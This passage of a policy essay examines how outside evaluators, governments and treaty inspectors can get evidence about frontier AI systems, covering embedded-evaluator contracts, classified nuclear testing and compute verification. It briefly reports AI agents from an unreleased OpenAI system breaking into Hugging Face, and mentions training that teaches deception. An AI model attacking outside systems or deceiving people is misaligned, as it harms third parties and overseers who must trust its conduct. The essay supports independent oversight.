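Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but it too has relied on developers' cooperation. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that leading companies pledged in 2023 to share their systems with it. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had provided any system before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) still describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. Even as a government body, the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

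Cooperation can produce useful results. The American center found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI, which chose examples of successful work. A government can also pass a law requiring access, which METR cannot do.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

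On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators were to have access much like an employee's. Each company chooses its own evaluators.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays and had already joined in running a business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, also agreed to work with Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their terms.

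In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire analyzes their internal workings. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of Apollo's.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
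|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | six people for four months, with agreed systems, data and staff | redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
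| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks with a handful of systems and selected safety tests | redactions, and no results on systems used only inside OpenAI |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these on paper. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can complain about a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. But this description comes from Anthropic, and Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both developers wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

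The last restriction on Transluce is serious because its current terms would prevent it from publishing any results on a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one such system. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but the public will not.

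If an engineer tells Apollo's staff that OpenAI skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. It must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR story. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages.

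In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if other employees believe the two, they may avoid evaluators even when their contracts allow contact.

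The arrangement at OpenAI falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and METR's first task, a study of misbehavior in one large training run, is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027. Transluce's first assessment was due to begin in early December, so its final report will be better evidence of how the terms work than the announcement was.

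### Nuclear tests of AI systems

State secrecy also applies to testing whether an AI system could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic began working on this in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. In 2025 the company announced that the two had developed a program to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said the program was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

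Outsiders can question the public version of Claude, but they do not know which answers would help a bomb builder. The agency does, but much of what it knows is classified. An outsider who found a dangerous answer might also be unable to publish it, because American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private person produces it. That restriction did not apply to an unwelcome estimate of a Soviet test's yield if the estimate came from open records.

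This secrecy has a good reason: a list of the nuclear questions that a system answers well would help people who want to misuse it. But the secrecy also hides how good the testing is, and both the company and the agency would like people to believe that the testing works. The government could give a few outside experts clearances, as AFTAC did with its review panel, and let them publish a short unclassified judgment. The experts would need to report to someone other than the agency whose work they were judging.

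### Reasons for confidentiality, and some remedies

Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep ordinary evaluations private. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see answer probabilities may be able to work out a system's size and design. Someone who knows exactly how a safety filter fails could tell others how to get past it, and test transcripts may contain hazardous details about pathogens. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

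Most of these risks require a company to control only particular details, such as a pathogen's name or the design of a filter. It can remove those without deciding whether the public learns that its system is dangerous. Cases are harder when the information a company wants to keep secret is also the evidence of danger. If a training method taught a system to deceive people, the company may regard the method as valuable property, but readers need to know about it to understand the danger.

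A better contract would let the developer correct errors and remove agreed kinds of secrets, but not veto the report. The contract could also give the developer a fixed period to repair a flaw before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September 2026 include time for repairs. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, since nobody can exploit that finding and the delay mostly helps the company.

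*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, and full reports for company boards and sometimes regulators, with shorter public versions. It also proposes "safe harbors", which would legally protect people who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practices. A researcher who tries to defeat a safety filter may be breaking the product's terms of use, and a safe harbor would keep the company from suing. It would not necessarily protect an employee who talked to the researcher. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that would benefit from easier access, though this does not make the proposals wrong.

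Disclosing the terms is the easiest remedy. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disclosure cannot replace missing evidence, but it lets readers know whether evaluators found no problem or were not allowed to look.

### Evidence that stays with the developer

The Soviet Union could keep seismologists out of Kazakhstan, but stations in Norway and Canada still recorded the waves from its explosions. An AI developer can train a system and use it internally without producing any comparable signal. Outsiders may see the building and perhaps estimate its electricity use, but the training data, test results and reasoning remain on computers that the developer controls.

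Outsiders can still get some evidence. Developers such as DeepSeek have published the weights of their systems, so anyone with suitable computers can test them. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists three evaluations from 2025 with "No company involvement", covering systems from DeepSeek and Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This is close to the independent access that the WWSSN gave seismologists, though it does not extend to the company's internal records or unreleased systems.

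Victims can also have evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had evidence because the agents had attacked it. If they had misbehaved only inside OpenAI, nobody outside the company would have had records of it.

Within a country, courts can order companies to hand over documents, and a false answer can be a crime. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. No court has the same power to force evidence from a foreign government that is hiding its own AI program.

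### Judging an alleged breach of an AI agreement

Suppose several countries agree not to train any system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and one accuses another of doing so in secret. Satellite photographs show a large data center. An expert might estimate from its size and power supply that it holds 100,000 chips. The time needed to reach the limit is

T = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip and u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, T is about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

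The expert could say that the country was able to break the limit in a month, but not that it had, because the same chips might have been used that month to answer customers' questions. In seismological terms, she had detected the data center and estimated its capacity but had not identified what it was doing. American officials missed that distinction with the Kara Sea earthquake in 1997.

To go further, she would need internal records, which the accused country would control. Countries would therefore have to agree on access before any dispute, including which records each must keep, who holds copies and how inspectors can detect alterations. Countries are unlikely to share the details of their best AI systems as freely as they share seismic records. A small group of inspectors might see the records under secrecy rules, but everyone else would have to rely on the inspectors' word.

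A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof may eventually help. It lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A country might use one to prove that a declared training run had stayed under the limit. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations. A proof about the declared run also would not reveal a second, undeclared run. The highest level of auditing that Brundage and colleagues describe, which would rule out serious deception by a company, is not yet feasible even with the company's cooperation.

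An agreement would also have to settle what happens when a country refuses to open its records. A country that is cheating will refuse if there are no consequences, but if refusal counts as proof of a breach, a rival can make an accusation just to see valuable secrets. The 1996 test-ban treaty leaves a similar decision to a vote of its council, but the members will at least have seismograms to examine first.
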